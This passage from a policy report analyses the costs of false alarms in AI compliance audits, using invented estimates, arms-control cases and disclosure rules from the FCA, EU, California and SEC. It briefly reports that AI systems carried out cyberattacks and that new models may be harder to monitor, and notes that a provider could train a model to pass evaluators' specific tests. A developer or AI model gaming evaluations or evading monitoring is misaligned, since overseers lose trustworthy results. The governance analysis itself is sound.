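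These warnings are weak evidence of the size of the harm, because lawyers include them partly to protect the company from later lawsuits. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls such filings mostly boilerplate. The financial figures in the filings are more useful. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. With that much cash, a company can wait out a few bad months before it raises more. A smaller developer that needs money during a deep audit has to accept whatever price investors offer.

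### A worked estimate

A hypothetical developer complies with the rules. It is privately held, is worth $30 billion and has annual revenue of $2 billion, half of which is profit before fixed costs. One large customer brings in $600 million a year, a government contract brings in $200 million, and many small customers bring in the rest. The company plans to raise $3 billion. The authority escalates to a deep audit, the news gets out, and the audit finds nothing wrong.

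If the large customer leaves, the company needs two years to replace it and loses $600 million in profit. If the government suspends its contract for a year, the company loses $100 million. Small customers who leave stay away for a year.

The fundraising loss arises because investors pay less than the company is worth, even after its value is reduced to account for lost customers. At a fair price, $3 billion buys 9.1% of the company. At a 7% discount, it buys 9.7%, and the existing owners give away about $204 million. The three discounts in the table are the British reputational loss, the American gap after two months and the American gap after a year. All the other inputs are guesses.

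| Source of harm | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the large customer leaves | 5%: $30m | 20%: $120m | 60%: $360m |
| Chance that the government suspends its contract | 10%: $10m | 30%: $30m | 100%: $100m |
| Share of small customers who leave | 1%: $6m | 3%: $18m | 10%: $60m |
| Discount when raising money | 1.4%: $39m | 7%: $204m | 11.7%: $357m |
| Total | $85m | $372m | $877m |

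The middle estimate is about 1.2% of the company's value. The large customer and the fundraising discount each change the total by more than $300 million between the low and high cases, while the other two rows together change it by less than $150 million. The first things to find out for a real estimate are therefore when the company next needs to raise money and on what terms its biggest customers can leave. With the invented trigger, the large customer's decision depends on whether it can accept a 46% risk of violation.

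The harm depends as much on when the company raises money as on the size of the discount. If the company can wait until investors have forgotten the matter, the middle estimate falls to $168 million. The American evidence suggests that investors could take a while to forget, since the gap there was still widening months later.

Secrecy reduces the expected harm in every row. If outsiders have only a 50% chance of learning of the escalation, the expected harm halves to $186 million in the middle case. Before the audit, when the company faces a 5% chance of a false alarm, the expected harm is about $19 million even if every escalation becomes public. An insurer could cover such a loss, but without insurance each of the few wrongly suspected companies bears the full $372 million.

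An authority estimating the cost to society should count less than the company's full $372 million loss, because new investors gain the $204 million that existing owners lose, and rivals pick up some of the customers. The company will still weigh the full amount when it decides how hard to fight an escalation.

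## Estimating the harm between states

States have no share price, so estimates of the harm between them have to rest on a few cases from arms control. A false alarm could hurt relations in five ways:

- The accused state suffers a public humiliation when foreigners search its property.
- It retaliates, for instance by obstructing inspectors elsewhere.
- One side withdraws from the agreement.
- Inspectors at an innocent site see secrets that have nothing to do with the suspicion.
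- A state that already wants to use force takes the suspicion as a pretext.

In two well-known cases, from 1993 and 1999, the United States suspected a violation and inspectors found none. The 2025 dispute over Iran is the most relevant to the use of force, but it was not a false alarm in the same sense.

### The Yinhe

In July 1993 the Chinese container ship Yinhe set out for the Persian Gulf. American intelligence agencies believed it was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. John Tkacik, then a State Department China analyst, recalled in an oral history that he and his colleagues thought the intelligence was "solid gold" (van Heijst 2018, *Spy vs Spy*). They feared that China would get rid of the evidence if they raised the matter too soon, so they waited until the ship had left Chinese ports.

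American officials first tried quietly to persuade China to call the ship back. In early August China made the dispute public, denied that the chemicals were on board and accused the United States of bullying. American warships and aircraft followed the ship while diplomats looked for a Gulf state that would let it dock. Saudi officials led an inspection of the ship's 600 containers at the port of Dammam. The container the Americans most wanted to see held toys and ballpoint pens. The State Department admitted that the search had found neither chemical and called the inconvenience "unfortunate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*.

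China demanded a public apology and $13 million in damages, which was China's own estimate and covered only financial losses. The political stakes were larger, because the United States had recently imposed trade sanctions over China's alleged export of missile parts to Pakistan, and a vote on Beijing's bid for the Olympic Games was less than three weeks away. The Los Angeles Times reported in *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* that Chinese officials argued that if American intelligence was wrong about the ship, it could be wrong about the missile parts too.

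The affair embarrassed the United States at least as much as China. Tkacik called it a propaganda coup for China, which later cited the ship when dismissing other American claims. Former CIA director Robert Gates worried that officials would become "super-cautious". One senior official thought even a failed search had an advantage, because it would show other countries that the United States was prepared to act.

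The invented numbers from earlier illustrate how much credibility an accuser should lose after a false accusation. Suppose an observer thinks the accuser is equally likely to have used the original trigger, under which 54% of escalations are false alarms, or the stricter one, under which 16% are. If the accusation turns out to be false, the observer should raise the probability of the looser trigger to 77%. The chance that the next accusation is correct then falls from 65% to 54%. That loss of credibility is real but doesn't justify ignoring the accuser altogether, and China had its own reasons for going further.

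The search also did not persuade some American officials, who still believed that the ship had left China with the chemicals and that the crew had unloaded or dumped them on the way. An inspection in early September was weak evidence about what the ship had carried in July. Tkacik could not rule out that China had planted the information.

### Kumchang-ri

The Agreed Framework of 1994 barred North Korea from building new graphite-moderated reactors, the kind it had used to make plutonium. In return, an international consortium would supply fuel oil and two reactors of another type. American analysts later suspected that tunnels near the village of Kumchang-ri were meant for a secret reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* explains that the crew that had built North Korea's main nuclear complex was working there, and that dams and a pipeline looked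 like parts of a cooling system.

The suspicion reached the press in 1998. Quinones, a former State Department official, argued in *North Korea's Underground Construction* that members of the US intelligence community had leaked it to influence policy toward North Korea. He favored an inspection before anyone drew conclusions.

The accord was in danger long before an inspection took place. Congress threatened to cut off American funding for it, partly because of the suspected violation and partly because North Korea had launched a long-range missile over Japan that August. The Clinton administration kept the funding by agreeing to review its policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*. In this case, the side that suspected a violation threatened to abandon the agreement. The accused side can also threaten to leave, as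 North Korea did in 1993 when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked for a special inspection, although the IAEA had good grounds for suspicion then.

North Korea first asked for $300 million to open the site. Talks that began in November 1998 ended the following March with an agreement in which North Korea "invited" an American delegation and the United States promised a step to improve relations. The step was a pilot farming project. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that her government had not agreed to pay compensation, in a statement reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-North Korea Agreement on Suspect Site* (1999). But NTI describes the deal as food in place of cash, and values the 600,000 tons that North Korea received at about $300 million. The Arms Control Association's figures suggest that $300 million is too high as a price for access. The United States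 had already donated 500,000 tons in 1998, so its food aid rose by only 100,000 tons in the year of the visit.

Fourteen Americans went to North Korea in May 1999 and spent two full days underground after an initial tour. They measured and filmed all the tunnels in the main complex, most of which were still bare rock, and saw no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The State Department concluded on 25 June that the site did not violate the Agreed Framework, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) records. According to FAS's *Kumchangni*, the site was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for extracting plutonium, but could support such a facility after substantial changes. Skeptics pointed to satellite images of increased activity before the visit and asked whether North Korea had removed equipment. The State Department replied that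 construction was not far enough along for anyone to expect equipment there.

The false alarm did not visibly damage relations. The day after the inspectors left, presidential envoy William Perry arrived in Pyongyang to discuss a major expansion of ties. A second team found the tunnels still empty a year later, according to *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000). The visit was probably less humiliating because North Korea could present it as an invitation and received something in return. But a state that gains from opening an empty site has less reason to be open about the next one.

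The visit also gave foreign officials the dimensions of a site that North Korea had been unwilling to open, and a plan of underground tunnels is useful to anyone who might want to bomb them. There is no evidence that this disclosure harmed North Korea. The Yinhe inspection revealed less, since the inspectors saw only ordinary cargo.

### Iran and the finding of June 2025

The IAEA checks that states without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. A safeguards agreement sets out each state's duties, and a Board of 35 governments decides whether the state has met them. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its agreement. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) gives the vote as 19 in favor and 3 against, with 11 abstentions.

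The resolution, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), is based on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. Iran had not credibly explained the uranium particles that inspectors found at those sites. The Board added that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons. It also expressed support for the talks then under way between Iran and the United States.

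Iran International reported that Iran rejected the finding as politically motivated the same day and announced a new uranium enrichment facility in response. Israel began its attack the next day. The United States also took part in the attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities, which IAEA (2025) dates to 13–24 June.

The parties disagree about whether the finding contributed to the attack. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, quoted by Dawn, said that Israel had used the resolution "as a final pretext". Israel cited the finding in a letter to the Security Council, published by the United Nations, but also cited intelligence that Iran had sped up secret work on a weapon. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told Al Jazeera it was "absolutely absurd" to treat an IAEA report as permission for an attack, according to The National (2025).

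The chronology suggests that Israel would probably have attacked anyway. Ynet's *Netanyahu* reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had given the order in November 2024, and that the original date was late April 2025. *The Israel–Iran War*, from the BESA Center, an Israeli think tank, ties the eventual date to President Trump's 60-day deadline for negotiations, which expired the day before the attack. But Netanyahu also said he had fixed the exact timing only two weeks earlier, according to The Nightly's *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year*, so the IAEA's proceedings could have influenced it. Either way, the finding gave Israel an argument to use afterward.

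Iran's case differs from that of the Yinhe's owners because no inspection has shown that Iran was complying. The Board also voted after six years of inquiries, whereas an escalation starts an inquiry. But the Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb, and the IAEA had not directly accused it of doing so. One can therefore accept the finding and still think that Israel misused it. False alarms could be misused too, because a state looking for a pretext would not wait for the inspection to end.

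### Iran's cooperation with inspectors since the attack

By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many of the Iranian facilities that had not been attacked, Grossi told the Board (IAEA, 2025). Iran and the IAEA had agreed on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. The Board then passed another resolution, which urged Iran to implement safeguards fully and account for its enriched uranium, and Iran responded by formally canceling the agreement, Davenport (2025) reported in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. This is better evidence of retaliation than the events of June, when a vote and a bombing campaign came a day apart. But Iran was reacting to public pressure from the Board after a war, and neither China nor North Korea is known to have cut back inspections over its false alarm.

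A second war began on 28 February 2026, and more nuclear facilities came under attack, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In June, the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution regretting that Iran had still not remedied its breach (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026).

In late November 2026 inspectors still had no access to the sites bombed in June 2025. Nobody outside Iran could account for its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the only inspections of the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects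 unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

Iran has not renounced its safeguards agreement and says it will resume full implementation when conditions allow, but it says it cannot discuss inspections while the US president threatens further attacks. It has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and asked the IAEA to keep what it learns confidential (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026)). The reward gives Iran a reason to worry about what people with access might sell, and a convenient argument for keeping them out, even though it is not evidence that inspectors have leaked anything.

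### Which suspicions about AI could be settled quickly

No state has yet accused another of breaking an AI agreement that provides for inspections, so this section relies on analogy. The speeds in the table are rough judgments for cases where the accused state cooperates.

| Suspicion | What could settle it | Speed | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A building is an undeclared data center | Satellite images, then a visit | Days to weeks | Whether others exist elsewhere |
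| A declared data center uses more power than reported | Meter readings and the utility's records | Days | What the chips were computing |
| A site holds more chips than declared | A count and a check of serial numbers | Weeks | Whether someone moved chips before the visit |
| A training run had a forbidden purpose | Code, training data, logs and interviews | Months, if ever | Whether the records are complete, and how the developer meant to use the model |

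Visitors can see whether a building is full of chips, much as they can see whether a tunnel contains a reactor. A large site's electricity use is also hard to disguise, and a meter reading reveals almost nothing about the models inside.

The purpose of a training run is much harder to establish. A model for designing medicines and one for designing toxins could run on the same chips and draw the same power. Even after reading the code, inspectors might disagree about what the developer intended. At Kumchang-ri, the Americans could determine that the tunnels were unsuitable for a reactor without proving what they were for. An AI inspector may have no equivalent physical fact to rely on.

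AI is also a worse case than Kumchang-ri in other respects. Turning the tunnels into a nuclear plant would have taken major construction, which later visits could have detected. A developer can adapt a finished model to another purpose out of sight and with far less work. After the inspections of both the ship and the tunnels, there were doubts about whether the accused had removed the evidence, and deleting a file is much faster than emptying a container. Secrets are also more exposed, because an inspector could copy a model's weights. For an innocent state, losing its best model to a rival could outweigh any embarrassment.

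The designer of an agreement could set limits on things inspectors can measure, such as chips and power. That would make false alarms easier to resolve, but a state could stay within the limits and still train a dangerous model.

### A rival that speeds up

The most important harm for AI may come if the accuser or a third state responds to a suspected violation by speeding up its own program. The historical evidence for this is poor. Chinese media have said that the United States cut off the Yinhe's satellite navigation, and the South China Morning Post links the humiliation to China's decision to start building its own system in 1994. But the same newspaper's *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent* cites a retired military official who traced the program to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996. That crisis can't explain a start in 1994, though it may explain the later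 spending. Either way, China was responding to its dependence on an American system, not to suspected cheating by another state.

A simple model makes the rival's choice clearer. Suppose a state sees an escalation against its treaty partner. Speeding up now costs C, which includes the damage to the agreement. If the state waits t months for the result and the partner turns out to be innocent, it pays nothing. If the partner is guilty, the state has lost ground worth d a month and still has to speed up. With a probability p that the partner is in violation, waiting is cheaper when

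p × (d × t + C) < C, or t < (C / d) × (1 − p) / p

Suppose speeding up does as much harm as losing six months of ground. With the original trigger, the chance of violation is 46% and the state can wait about seven months. With the stricter trigger, the chance is 84% and the state can wait just over one month. A state that ignores the base rate and puts the chance at 94% would wait only 11 days. At Kumchang-ri, more than seven months passed between the start of talks and the American verdict.

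The model assumes that the audit gives a definite answer. If it cannot, as may happen when the audit tries to determine the purpose of a training run, waiting is worth much less. The model also leaves out how the accused state will react. An innocent state that sees its rival buying more chips may suspect that the rival is preparing to break the agreement, and speed up as well. Both would then be racing because of a violation that never happened, and the audit might clear the accused state too late to stop them.

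## Deciding who is told

An authority can prevent much of the harm described so far by keeping an escalation quiet until the deep audit ends. But secrecy also harms customers, who cannot line up a second supplier if they don't know about an escalation, and compliant developers, who get no credit when the authority leaves them alone.

The first five options in the table run from most secret to most open during an audit. The sixth concerns what happens at the end of the audit, and an authority can combine it with any of the first four.

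| What the authority does | Whom this protects | Whom it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds its reason even from the audited party | Whistleblowers, and the audit itself, because the party does not know what to hide | An innocent party, which cannot explain a harmless anomaly |
| Tells only the party | The party's reputation | Customers and investors who go on relying on the party |
| Tells other authorities too | People whom another authority can help, such as the victims of a cyberattack | The party, if a recipient is careless or belongs to a rival state |
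| Confirms an audit that is already public | Observers who would otherwise depend on rumors | The party, which can no longer hope that people will doubt the rumor |
| Announces the audit and names the party | Customers, investors and anyone who might come forward with evidence | Every innocent party that trips the trigger |
| Publishes only its findings | Innocent parties | A violator's customers, until the audit ends |

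### Britain's dispute over naming firms

British finance offers the fullest recent test of these options. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, normally named a firm under investigation only in "exceptional circumstances". In February 2024 it proposed to name firms whenever it judged that doing so would serve the public interest. It hoped publicity would deter misconduct and encourage witnesses to come forward. Freshfields' *FCA publicity consultation* (2025), a law firm's account of the dispute, adds that the FCA also wanted to educate the industry and considered the "exceptional circumstances" rule a high bar.

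Financial firms objected strongly. In November 2024 the FCA offered a milder version, which would have given a firm ten business days' warning instead of one day's warning before an announcement.

A House of Lords committee was still not convinced. Its February 2025 report found that the new test would give the FCA considerable discretion and could damage firms before anyone had established the facts, according to WiredGov's *Failings in FCA proposals to publish enforcement investigations highlighted by Committee report* (2025). The chairman, Lord Forsyth, complained that the FCA had recognized this danger less than 18 months earlier. He also cited FCA figures showing that investigations lasted three to four years on average and that 56% ended with no further action. He concluded that half the firms under investigation could suffer undeserved damage to their reputations.

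The 56% is close to the 54% of escalations that are false alarms under the invented trigger, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. An investigation can end without action because there was too little evidence, which does not prove the firm innocent. The FCA also did not propose to name every firm it investigated. Freshfields also quotes the FCA as saying that around 60% of its investigations into firms concern the activities of unregulated firms, which are often frauds. If the 56% and the 60% describe the same cases, the share of investigations into regulated firms that ended without action could be from zero to 100%.

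The length of the investigations is the more troubling figure, because both secrecy and publicity do more harm the longer an audit lasts. With the invented trigger, 350 escalations involve 160 violators and 190 innocent parties. If each deep audit takes three and a half years, secrecy leaves the violators' customers uninformed for a total of 560 years, and publicity leaves innocent parties under suspicion for a total of 665 years. If each takes six months, the totals fall to 80 and 95 years. Making audits faster therefore does more good than choosing between secrecy and publicity. The Lords committee similarly urged the FCA to concentrate first on speeding up its investigations.

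Fundraising makes long investigations especially costly. The hypothetical developer in the earlier estimate lost $204 million by raising money at a 7% discount. If it raises money every 18 months, it would do so at least twice during a three-and-a-half-year investigation.

The committee also asked the FCA to weigh costs and benefits before making a change of this kind. The FCA's policy was to produce a cost-benefit analysis only for rules and guidance on rules. The British share-price study described earlier could not have substituted for one, because the companies in it had all broken the rules.

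### What the FCA kept

In a letter of 11 March 2025, the FCA told Parliament's Treasury Committee that, because of the weight of opposition, it was dropping the plan for regulated firms carrying out authorized business. It went ahead with three narrower kinds of disclosure, which had drawn broad support and much less concern. These took effect on 3 June 2025, according to AIMA's *FCA confirms it will not go ahead with the "name and shame* (2025), a notice from an investment industry body that had opposed the plan.

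The FCA can now name someone it suspects of providing financial services without authorization, or of an offense linked to unregulated activity. It can do this to warn consumers or to help its investigation, for instance by encouraging witnesses to come forward. It explained that it has no supervisory tools for unregulated firms. With a regulated firm, it can usually protect customers without telling the public. An AI authority could apply the same reasoning to a developer that operates beyond its reach or ignores its orders, since a public warning may then be the only way to protect users.

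The FCA can also confirm an investigation that is already public, but only if the disclosure came from the firm, an affiliated company or a public body in Britain or a partner country. It may describe the nature of the investigation only to the extent that this is also public. A newspaper report does not count, so a reporter with an anonymous source cannot make the FCA confirm an investigation.

The FCA can describe an investigation without identifying anyone, to show other firms what kind of conduct worries it. This suits an industry with thousands of firms better than it suits AI, which has few leading developers.

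Suppose an AI authority announces that it has escalated exactly one audit, and observers have no clue which. With the invented trigger, the chance that any particular developer is in violation depends on how many there are:

- Among 40 developers, it is 2.2%. This is lower than the 5% before the announcement, because observers also learn that the authority did not escalate the other 39 audits.
- Among eight, it is 6.7%.
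- Among two, it is 23%.

Anonymity can therefore work even in a small group, as long as nothing else points to one member. But if the press has just reported an incident at one of eight developers, most observers will guess that the announcement is about that developer. If they are wrong, the announcement harms a company that the authority has not escalated against.

### What the EU's rules cover

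The EU's rules for AI audits protect the contents of a case better than the fact that the case exists. Under Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission generally may not disclose business secrets in the documents it obtains for formal proceedings. If it decides that a supposed secret is not confidential, or that an overriding interest justifies disclosure, the company has a week to object. Outside experts who evaluate a model must also keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols.

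A provider under evaluation doesn't learn everything either. A request for information must state its purpose, so the provider has some idea of the Commission's concerns. But the Commission can make the provider switch off logs of its access to the model, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. A provider that could read the evaluators' prompts might work out which behavior worried them and train the model to pass those particular tests. Without the logs, though, an innocent provider would find it harder to show that a bad result came from a faulty test, and would have less evidence if someone misused the access to copy the model.

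The provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving preliminary findings. Even then, only named outside lawyers and experts may see the unredacted documents, and they are not allowed to share the contents with the provider. An innocent provider could therefore spend months under suspicion without seeing the evidence against it.

A customer that builds products on the model may learn more than the general public if it filed a complaint that led to the proceedings, because the Commission must hear its views before closing them. The regulation gives other customers no such right.

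The regulation's articles on opening and closing proceedings contain no rule on publication, and neither do the AI Act's own articles on evaluating general-purpose models and fining their providers. The Commission could announce a case on the first day or never mention it.

EU competition law is more definite. Regulation 773/2004 lets the Commission announce that it has opened proceedings, but only after informing the parties. Regulation 1/2003 requires the Commission to publish its main final decisions, with the names of the parties and any penalties, while respecting business secrets. The Commission usually announces that it has opened proceedings and adds that this does not prejudge the outcome. After an unannounced inspection, it often identifies the industry without naming the companies.

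The Commission has also named companies early under other laws. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act over sexualized images linked to its AI tool Grok (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). In a foreign subsidies case, it named the online marketplace Temu after reaching only a preliminary view that the company had failed to answer its requests, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). These precedents suggest that the Commission will name an AI developer when it opens formal proceedings, although the AI rules don't require it to. A developer that wants advance warning of an announcement would be safer with an explicit rule like the one in competition law.

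### The first EU requests, in August 2026

The procedural regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. News reports give several dates for the first requests for information, partly because they describe different events. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent them on 24 August. On 26 August, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed in an interview that the Commission had used its new powers that week (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). AFP's report gives 1 September, which is the date of the Commission's announcement.

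Accounts of the questions also differ. MLex reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had to explain their safety and security measures and how they train their models. Euractiv reported that those companies were asked about copyright, and that some developers of the most advanced models received separate questions about safety. Mätzler's account is closer to Euractiv's, because he says that only providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about the duties that apply to such models.

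The Commission chose which companies to ask, though a letter to more than 30 of them looks like a routine check. Virkkunen said the copyright questions went to developers who had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. An outsider with a list of those recipients could have inferred that each had probably failed to do at least one of these things.

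The safety questions were harder to interpret. Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent them to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some. Few outsiders could therefore have told whether the Commission was satisfied with a developer that received no questions or was already examining it closely by other means.

The Commission withheld the recipients' names, which spared them these guesses, but companies that had not received a request got no public credit for it. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received requests, and none replied immediately.

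### OpenAI and Anthropic in October

OpenAI and Anthropic soon lost this protection. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from them after AI systems had carried out cyberattacks. On 14 October, Virkkunen discussed the AI Office's requests in a Dublin speech without naming any company, but Euronews named both the same day. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds from the Euronews report that the two companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient.

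The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were probably separate from the August ones. They concerned particular incidents. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources date them to October and say the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organizations in the EU. Virkkunen was probably describing the August round in her October speeches, because they covered the same subjects as her August interview, including security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

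By late November, a Commission spokesperson was describing the questions in some detail. Uuk reported that they covered the number of incidents, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. In early December, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies.

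The Commission had moved from naming nobody to confirming two names on the record. The FCA's rules would not have allowed that confirmation if the names first became public through press reports. It still helped the two companies, because some headlines had already described the requests as an investigation, and an official statement that the Commission had gone no further than the requests corrected that impression.

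However, the Commission's description of its methods makes such a request more revealing. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal technical dialogue as the AI Office's first choice and adds that the office may use its formal powers where dialogue is not sufficient. When a developer already in dialogue receives a formal request, observers can infer that the dialogue probably failed to answer the office's questions. They cannot infer that the developer broke the law, because its documents may have been incomplete for innocent reasons, or the office may have wanted answers that carry a fine if false.

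According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. That would show how it intends to use the discretion the AI rules give it.

### Withholding names in California and Britain

California protects information one step earlier, when a developer reports an incident that might lead to an escalation. Under the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

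The state's public records law does not apply to these reports, so a journalist cannot obtain one through a records request. But the office and the state's attorney general may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, as long as they consider the risks to trade secrets and security. Starting in 2027, the office must also publish an anonymous, aggregated summary of incidents each year.

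Confidentiality gives developers less reason to play down an incident, and other agencies can still act on the report. Customers learn little from an annual summary, though, because it may appear long after the incident and does not name the supplier. The anonymity may also fail if the summary mentions an unusual accident that the press has already covered, because readers will connect the two.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published test results both with and without the models' names. In May 2024, it published results for five models identified only by colors. Later that year, it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results under the models' names.

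Neither publication revealed an escalation. The institute is not a regulator and relies on developers' cooperation, and the named tests were part of preparations for a release. A developer can accept publicity for such tests without appearing to be under suspicion. Color names protect developers by letting outsiders see what advanced models can do without learning which one did badly, so they don't help a customer choose between two models.

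### What publicity can achieve

The best evidence for publicity comes from *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson's study of the U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces and fines employers for safety violations. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about violations when the fines exceeded a cutoff of around $40,000. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff had similar records, so Johnson could compare what happened nearby when OSHA issued a press release and when it didn't.

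After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers. Injuries also fell. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

That is a strong argument for publicity when an authority has few inspectors. But OSHA issued its press releases after inspectors had finished an inspection, found specific violations and set a fine, though the employer could still contest the result. Other employers could read what had gone wrong and check their own premises. An announcement that an AI audit has escalated usually offers no comparable lesson, because the authority does not yet know what it will find.

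A calculation with invented losses shows when announcing a suspicion might add to the deterrent effect of publishing findings. Suppose a published violation costs a company $100 million in reputation, a public escalation that ends without a finding costs $50 million, and the deep audit detects every real violation and never blames an innocent company. If the authority publishes only findings, the invented trigger gives a violator an expected loss of $80 million and a compliant company no loss, so complying is worth $80 million.

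If the authority also announces escalations, a compliant company has a 5% chance of losing $50 million, which lowers the expected advantage of complying to $77.5 million. The announcements harm innocent companies and slightly weaken deterrence.

The answer changes if the deep audit detects only 60% of the violations it looks for. Complying is then worth $48 million if the authority publishes only findings, and $61.5 million if it also announces escalations, because the publicity still hurts violators who escape a finding. Announcements therefore add most to deterrence when deep audits are unreliable, which is also when an innocent developer finds it hardest to clear its name.

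Besides deterrence, an authority may announce an escalation because customers need to protect themselves before the audit ends, or because a public appeal may bring in witnesses. If an authority suspects that a model hospitals use to help choose treatments is giving dangerous advice, those hospitals cannot wait three years to find out. The authority might tell only those hospitals, although each extra recipient makes it harder to keep the matter confidential.

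### Choosing when to name a party

An authority that decides case by case whether to name a party sends a second signal, because observers will ask why it named this developer and not others. They may conclude that the evidence was unusually strong. If the authority escalates under the original trigger but names only parties that would also trip the stricter one, observers who know this will put the chance that a named party is in violation at 84% instead of 46%. The 19 innocent parties among those named will be worse off than if the authority had named every party it escalated.

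The FCA's old test carries a similar risk, because a firm that the FCA names in "exceptional circumstances" looks like an exceptional offender. Publishing the reason for each announcement, such as a need to find witnesses, would help.

A better rule would base naming on who needs the information, regardless of how strong the evidence is. An authority could commit in advance to naming any developer under escalation if hospitals or power companies rely on its model and could switch to another. The rule would treat innocent and guilty developers alike, so the decision to name one would add nothing to the suspicion the escalation creates.

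## Handling leaks and the costs of secrecy

Even under a rule for naming some developers, an authority would keep many escalations confidential, at least at first. Dozens of people may know about each one. Some own shares, some have to answer investors' questions, and any of them may talk to a reporter.

### Trading on a secret investigation

Blackburne, Kepler, Quinn and Taylor used freedom-of-information requests to obtain records of 12,861 formal SEC investigations that closed between 2000 and 2017 for their paper *Undisclosed SEC Investigations*. About 3,900 involved companies listed on the main US exchanges. Only 19% of these became public within ten trading days of opening and 44% by the time they closed, although the average investigation lasted more than three years.

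Share prices did not react when the SEC opened an investigation, because investors did not know about it. The median company's shares then fell relative to the market, by about 2% after 100 trading days, 5.7% after a year and 9.4% after two years. The investigations did not necessarily cause these losses, since the SEC looks for companies with something wrong. But an executive who knew about an investigation had a good reason to sell.

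Blackburne and colleagues tested whether executives did sell, using 2,771 investigations that stayed secret for at least ten trading days. They compared insiders' trades in those days with their trades on other days within a month of the investigation's opening. At the average company, insiders' trading did not change. In severe cases, where the company later restated its accounts because of fraud or its shares collapsed, the chance of an insider sale on any given day rose from 3% to about 4.5%.

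The extra selling came from officers, such as chief executives and general counsels, who are likely to hear of a subpoena first. Independent directors did not sell more than usual. Officers who traded in those ten days also did much better over the next six months than other officers in their industry, and better than on their own earlier trades.

The researchers defined severe cases partly by a later collapse in the share price, which could make ordinary selling look suspicious, but the result held when they counted only fraud restatements. Some of these officers may have known about the fraud for years and sold because the SEC had noticed it. The records don't show when the SEC contacted a company later in an investigation, so the study could miss trading at those points.

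AI audits create more ways to profit from inside information. The authority's staff and outside experts may know about an escalation, as well as the developer's officers. If the developer is private, any of them can sell shares in a listed company that owns part of it or supplies its chips. Employees who sell their own shares in the developer privately may know more than the buyers.

### When a company may stay silent

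Whether an American company must disclose an investigation depends on what else it has told investors, according to a 2022 law-firm article on JD Supra. In 2016 a federal court rejected a lawsuit against the film company Lions Gate for not telling investors about an SEC investigation. The company had made no statements about the transactions in question that needed correcting, and the potential penalty was less than 1% of one quarter's revenue.

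A company takes a bigger risk when it says something reassuring than when it stays silent. The US Supreme Court drew this distinction in 2024 in *Macquarie v. Moab*. Under the main rule on misleading statements, investors cannot sue over pure silence, but they can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out.

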